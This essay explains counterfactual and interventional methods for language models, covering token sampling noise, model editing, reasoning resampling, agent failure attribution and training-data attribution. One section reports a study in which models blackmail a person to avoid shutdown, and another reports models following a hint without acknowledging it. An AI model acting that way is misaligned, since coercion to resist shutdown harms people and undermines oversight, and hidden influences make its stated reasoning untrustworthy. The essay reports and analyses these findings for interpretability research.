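Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, stress a property called counterfactual stability. A different token can replace the original one only if the change multiplies the different token's probability by a larger factor than the original's. For example, if A and B are the only possible tokens and the change raises A's probability from 0.6 to 0.7, a model that wrote A must still write A.

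The simple sampler can break this rule when there are three tokens. Suppose that their probabilities change as follows:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 |

If the sampler lists the tokens in the order A, B, C, the original model writes B when u is between 0.4 and 0.7. The changed model writes B when u is between 0.1 and 0.6, so a third of the original Bs turn into Cs, even though B's probability rose more than C's. If the order is A, C, B, every B stays a B. The counterfactual answer therefore depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary list. Under the Gumbel-max mechanism, every B stays a B whatever the order.

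But stability alone does not determine the answer. Suppose the probability of token A falls from 0.5 to 0.2, that of B stays at 0.3, and that of C rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If the original token was B, the Gumbel-max mechanism keeps it in 77% of cases. Another stable rule moves probability only from tokens that lose it to tokens that gain it, so it always keeps B.

Ravfogel and colleagues also argue from the assumption that the sampler adds independent noise from one common distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. With more than two tokens, only Gumbel noise then reproduces the model's probabilities. The assumption follows a model of choice that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, and they acknowledge that they appeal to it as precedent. Like rank preservation, it is an assumption about pairing that the outputs cannot confirm. Chatzi and colleagues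 cite a later argument that even stability needs to be justified separately for each application. They also point out that the guarantee can fail when a system samples only from the most probable tokens, as many do.

### Experiments with counterfactual text

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a story, and it wrote about Captain Lyra, who seeks a wish-granting island and loses everyone she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh random noise, the new story diverged after a few words. With the original noise, it followed the old story for several sentences, but Maeve reached the island and got her lost love back. Under this sampling mechanism, the name affected the ending. Comparing the original with the freshly sampled story could not have shown this.

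They also replaced single tokens in answers to 2,000 questions. The text that followed was closer to the original when they reused the Gumbel-max noise than when they drew new noise. Reusing the random number in the simple sampler also kept the text closer to the original than drawing a new one, but not as close as reusing the Gumbel-max noise did.

In another test, Llama generated census records for 114 fictional people, with the same median income for men and women. When Chatzi and colleagues changed a person's sex and reused the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing the medians would not have shown this pattern. The result describes how the model generates records, not what would have happened to a real person, and the changes in individual records depend on the choice of mechanism.

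Ravfogel and colleagues used counterfactual text to look for side effects of changes to a model. Their 2024 experiments used GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, which newer models have long since surpassed. For each change, they took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue them for up to 25 tokens, and worked out what the changed model would have written with the same sampling noise. Since the sentences had nothing to do with the change, an ideal change would have left the continuations the same.

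The most precise method was MEMIT, which edits a single fact by adjusting some of a network's weights. One edit to GPT2-XL changed the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome, and another changed the koala's habitat from Australia to New Zealand. The edit distance, or how much of a text differs from the original, was 10 to 15%. Other methods, which steered the model's activations or trained it to follow instructions, altered the text more.

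Small effects on each token add up. If each of 25 tokens had a 2% chance of changing, about 40% of the texts would change somewhere, and the model would then sample every later token given a different context. An edit distance of 10 to 15% can therefore result from a very small change in the probabilities.

They also tested the edit on 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris. Only 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome as intended, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Some changed other details too. In one, a museum founded in Paris in 1308 became one founded in Rome in 1108 by a pope. This success rate does not predict how often the edit would succeed in new text, because the noise in these 75 texts had already favoured Paris. For example, if an edit lowered the probability of "Paris" from 0.5 to 0.4, 40% of new texts would say "Paris", compared with 80% of the counterfactual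 versions of texts that originally said it.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the same technique to education. It uses recovered noise to generate counterfactual versions of students' writing, with a setting that controls how strongly the noise keeps the new text close to the original.

### Should the words or the meaning carry over?

In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object to reusing noise token by token. In their example game, a language model meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual question is what it would have chosen if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Reusing the noise makes "2" more likely, because the noise behind the original choice favoured "2". But the original choice was cautious, and in the jungle the cautious options are 1 and 3.

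Free text causes a similar problem. If an intervention makes a model's biographies more typical of women, regenerating a biography with the same noise may keep some of the wording but change the person's profession.

Pona and colleagues instead add a variable for the meaning of an action, such as whether it is cautious. They infer the noise behind that variable, use it to calculate the variable's value in the new situation, and weight the model's possible actions by how well they fit that value. Suppose the model would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, only options 1 and 3 are cautious, and the calculation gives a 90% chance of caution. Options 1 and 3 then have a probability of 0.45 each, and option 2 has 0.1. The method needs only samples from the model, not its logits, but drawing many samples takes a lot of compute.

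They tested it on 250 biographies, using GPT2-XL and a classifier that identified professions. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with their method and 40% with token-level noise. When they changed a word in the prompts for Reddit comments, the most likely emotion changed in 2% and 32% of cases, respectively. These scores show that the method preserves the features it is designed to preserve, but not that the model would have written those texts, because no observation of the model reveals whether its caution or its choice of "2" should carry over.

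The two approaches suit different questions. Working out what this program would have printed requires the token-level mechanism it actually uses. Someone who uses a language model to simulate a cautious person may prefer to carry over the caution, but then has to decide which of the person's features to carry over.

### What a log can settle

A complete record of the sampler and its random numbers removes the uncertainty about what the program would have printed. In the two-token example, suppose the log records the simple sampler with A first. The changed model would have written A if the recorded u was 0.3, and B if it was 0.55.

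Recording only the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, may not be enough to find out what a model would have written. Suppose a model has written "My favourite colour is blue" and continued from there. To find out how it would have continued after "purple", a researcher gives it "My favourite colour is purple" as input and restarts the generator with the same seed. The model now picks the word after "purple" using the first random number, which it originally used to pick "My". Chatzi and colleagues avoid this by saving the generator's state at every token, which takes far less space than saving a noise value for every word in the vocabulary.

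The log also has to record which sampler was used. With u = 0.55, a sampler that lists B first would have produced A after the change. An exact answer can therefore be true of one run and still depend on an arbitrary detail of the software, so it may be weak evidence of the model's tendencies.

Even a saved state may not reproduce a run on a commercial server. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) notes that the precision of a replay depends on whether the server's calculations vary with the other requests in the same batch. Controlling the seed does not remove that variation.

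### Resampling a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. To find out which sentences matter, researchers cut the reasoning off partway and let the model continue many times. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) use this method for a measure they call "counterfactual importance". For each sentence, they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 in which the model writes another sentence in its place. They discard replacements similar in meaning to the original and measure how far apart the two distributions of final answers are.

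They applied this to 20 solutions of difficult mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt, such as those that went back on an earlier step, had more influence than calculations. A calculation may be essential to the answer, but when the plan makes it almost inevitable, the model will usually redo it if a researcher removes it.

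Despite its name, the measure answers an interventional query. It describes how replacing a sentence changes the answers that usually follow from the same beginning. Suppose that 60% of continuations are correct with a sentence and 50% without it. If the original run kept the sentence and was correct, the probability that it would also have been correct without the sentence could be anywhere from 17% to 83%, as in the two-token example. The interventional answer is the useful one for a researcher who wants to know what usually steers the model.

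Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied a test scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person to avoid being shut down. They took 20 blackmailing runs from each of four models and resampled 100 times from every sentence. Models often repeat a deleted idea, so they also kept resampling until the idea stopped reappearing. This took about one to four attempts for sentences about self-preservation, and removing them had almost no effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

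This is evidence that the models' stated wish to survive did not drive their decisions in these scenarios. Self-preservation could still have influenced them without appearing in what they wrote. The runs in which an idea never returns may also differ from other runs in more than that idea, because they were selected based on something that happened after the intervention.

Resampling can trace influences that the text does not mention. Macar and colleagues gave a model 40 multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, and chose runs in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of each run into a prompt without the hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence, so the hint had slightly shifted the reasoning at many steps. This result is also interventional,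 because every continuation used fresh randomness.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) avoids sampling noise by placing the same finished response after two different prompts and comparing the next-token probabilities at each position. This isolates the prompt's direct effect on each next-token distribution, with the preceding words of the response held fixed. The comparison is exact and needs no assumption about the sampler, because it does not determine which token the model would have picked or how the text would have continued after a different word.

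The prompts described moral disputes, with or without a suggestion that the story's author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, from 72.3% to 62.5%, but a search of 500 responses found only 113 that acknowledged it. Activations at the words of the question, and at line breaks and punctuation, carried a substantial part of the influence, which reading the model's reasoning would not have revealed.

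### Finding the step where an agent failed

An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching for information, running programs and sending messages. When it fails, developers want to know which step caused the failure. In much of the research, a person or another model reads the transcript to identify that step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the problem as predicting which step an annotator marked as the decisive mistake. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the annotator's label, but nobody has changed the step to see whether the failure goes away.

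Some researchers define the decisive step in an agent's failure as the earliest one whose correction would have led to success, but then have a model label that step from the transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that these labels cannot separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They want researchers to restore the agent to its earlier state, change only the part of its history that the explanation blames, and let it continue.

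*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step in a failed run, reruns the later steps, and looks for changes that turn failure into success. But a rerun can succeed by luck because it samples randomly again. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of success from every step, whatever it did before. If a developer makes a useless change at each of ten steps and reruns the agent once from each, the chance that at least one rerun succeeds is 1 - 0.7^10, or about 97%. *CausalFlow* lowers this risk by requiring that a repair keep working when the agent runs again. Comparing the repaired runs with reruns without a repair would measure how much of the success is luck.

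*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) compares whole distributions. It draws a step again from the same agent and measures how the outcomes shift, which answers an interventional query about that point in the run. Mahale shows why this can make an irrelevant step look decisive. In his example, an agent takes four steps:

1. It does something that has no effect on the outcome.
2. It retrieves a value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
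3. It does something else that has no effect.
4. It calls a tool, which uses the retrieved value 90% of the time and the opposite value otherwise.

The outcome is the average of the values at steps 2 and 4. In the run under study, both were 1, so the outcome was 1. The table shows how the average outcome changes if the agent draws one step again:

| Step drawn again | Later steps use new randomness | Later steps use the original randomness |
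|---|---|---|
| 1, no effect | -0.50 | 0 |
| 2, retrieval | -0.50 | -0.50 |
| 3, no effect | -0.05 | 0 |
| 4, tool call | -0.05 | -0.05 |

Rerunning the agent from step 1 with new randomness also repeats the retrieval, so step 1 seems as important as the retrieval. Keeping the original randomness makes the query counterfactual and removes this false effect.

A step can affect the outcome even if its entry in the last column is zero. In one run in ten, the tool uses the opposite of the retrieved value. In such a run, if the retrieved value was 1, the tool used 0 and the outcome was 0.5. Had the retrieved value been 0, the tool would have used 1 and the outcome would still have been 0.5, because the retrieval's direct effect and its effect through the tool cancel out. If the tool's value were held at 0, changing the retrieved value from 1 to 0 would have lowered the outcome from 0.5 to 0, which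 is the direct effect.

When several steps have similar effects, *Causal Agent Replay* chooses the latest one whose effect is clearly not zero. In 60 simulated runs of this example, this rule always chose the tool call. In 52 of those runs, the retrieval had the largest effect when the original randomness was kept. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the tool call is the point at which the agent became committed to the outcome, and the retrieval is the step whose own action made the difference.

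With the original randomness held fixed, correcting an error in a failed run tests whether the error was necessary for that failure, while adding an error to a successful run tests whether it would have been sufficient to cause a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 labels from runs into which researchers had inserted a single error. These labels reliably show where the error was inserted, but a natural failure may have several causes, none of them sufficient alone.

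If an agent deleted a file by mistake, removing the mistake from its message history does not bring back the file. The agent then continues with a history and a set of files that could not have occurred together. To learn the full effect of the mistake, a developer has to restart from before the deletion or repair both the history and the files.

Restarting an agent from a saved state with the same random seed may not reproduce the original continuation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, using a fixed set of rules in place of a language model. They restored each state five times with the same seed. The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the program's position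 in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers also restored that position, every copy matched the original.

Comparing the copies only with one another, or checking only the final grade, which was the same in every case, would not have revealed the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore ask researchers to report how often an unaltered restored run matches the original. When a hosted model makes exact replay impossible, they recommend repeating the runs and making a claim about distributions.

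These details may come to matter in law. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but the EU has postponed record-keeping duties for many high-risk systems until December 2027. Mahale proposes that the records include the random values behind each step. Without those values, an investigator could estimate how a step usually affects decisions but not calculate what would have happened to one applicant.

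### Would the model have done this without that example?

Training also depends on chance. It usually starts from random weights and processes the training examples in a random order, so two runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. The question of whether a model would still have given a dangerous answer without a particular training document therefore has an interventional and a counterfactual version.

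Suppose a developer trains 100 models with the document and 100 without it, each with a new seed. Of the models trained with it, 60 give the dangerous answer to a test question, compared with 50 of the others. Ignoring sampling error, the document raises the chance of that answer by 10 percentage points. But if a particular model saw the document and gave the dangerous answer, the chance that it would have done so without the document could again be anywhere from 17% to 83%.

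A developer who retrains with the same seed to find out what would have happened without one example still has to decide what else should stay the same. Suppose the program trains on four examples, two at a time, in the order C, A, D, B. If the developer removes A, the program can either keep the original groups, giving C alone and then D with B, or close the gap, giving C with D and then B alone. The two versions update the weights differently and can lead to different models. If the program instead shuffles the three remaining examples with the old seed, their order may also change. Each choice defines a separate counterfactual, and a developer who has the seed, the software and suitable hardware can calculate each one with a full training run.

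Researchers have increasingly defined the effect of training data over many possible training runs. In 2020, Vitaly Feldman defined how much a learning method memorises an example as the probability that a model trained with the example labels it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. Both probabilities are taken over all the randomness in training, so the definition is interventional.

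In 2025, Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues extended this approach with distributional training data attribution, which aims to predict how the distribution of a model's outputs over training runs would change if the training data changed. This can reveal effects that don't show up in an average, such as greater variation between the resulting models.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also reinterpreted influence functions, a common way to estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining. The usual justification assumes that training has a single best solution, which is not true of large neural networks. They showed that influence functions also arise as a limiting case of the distributional approach, without that assumption. On this reading, a high influence score is evidence that a document changes what training tends to produce, but it does not show that a particular model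 would have answered differently if the document had been missing from its own training run.
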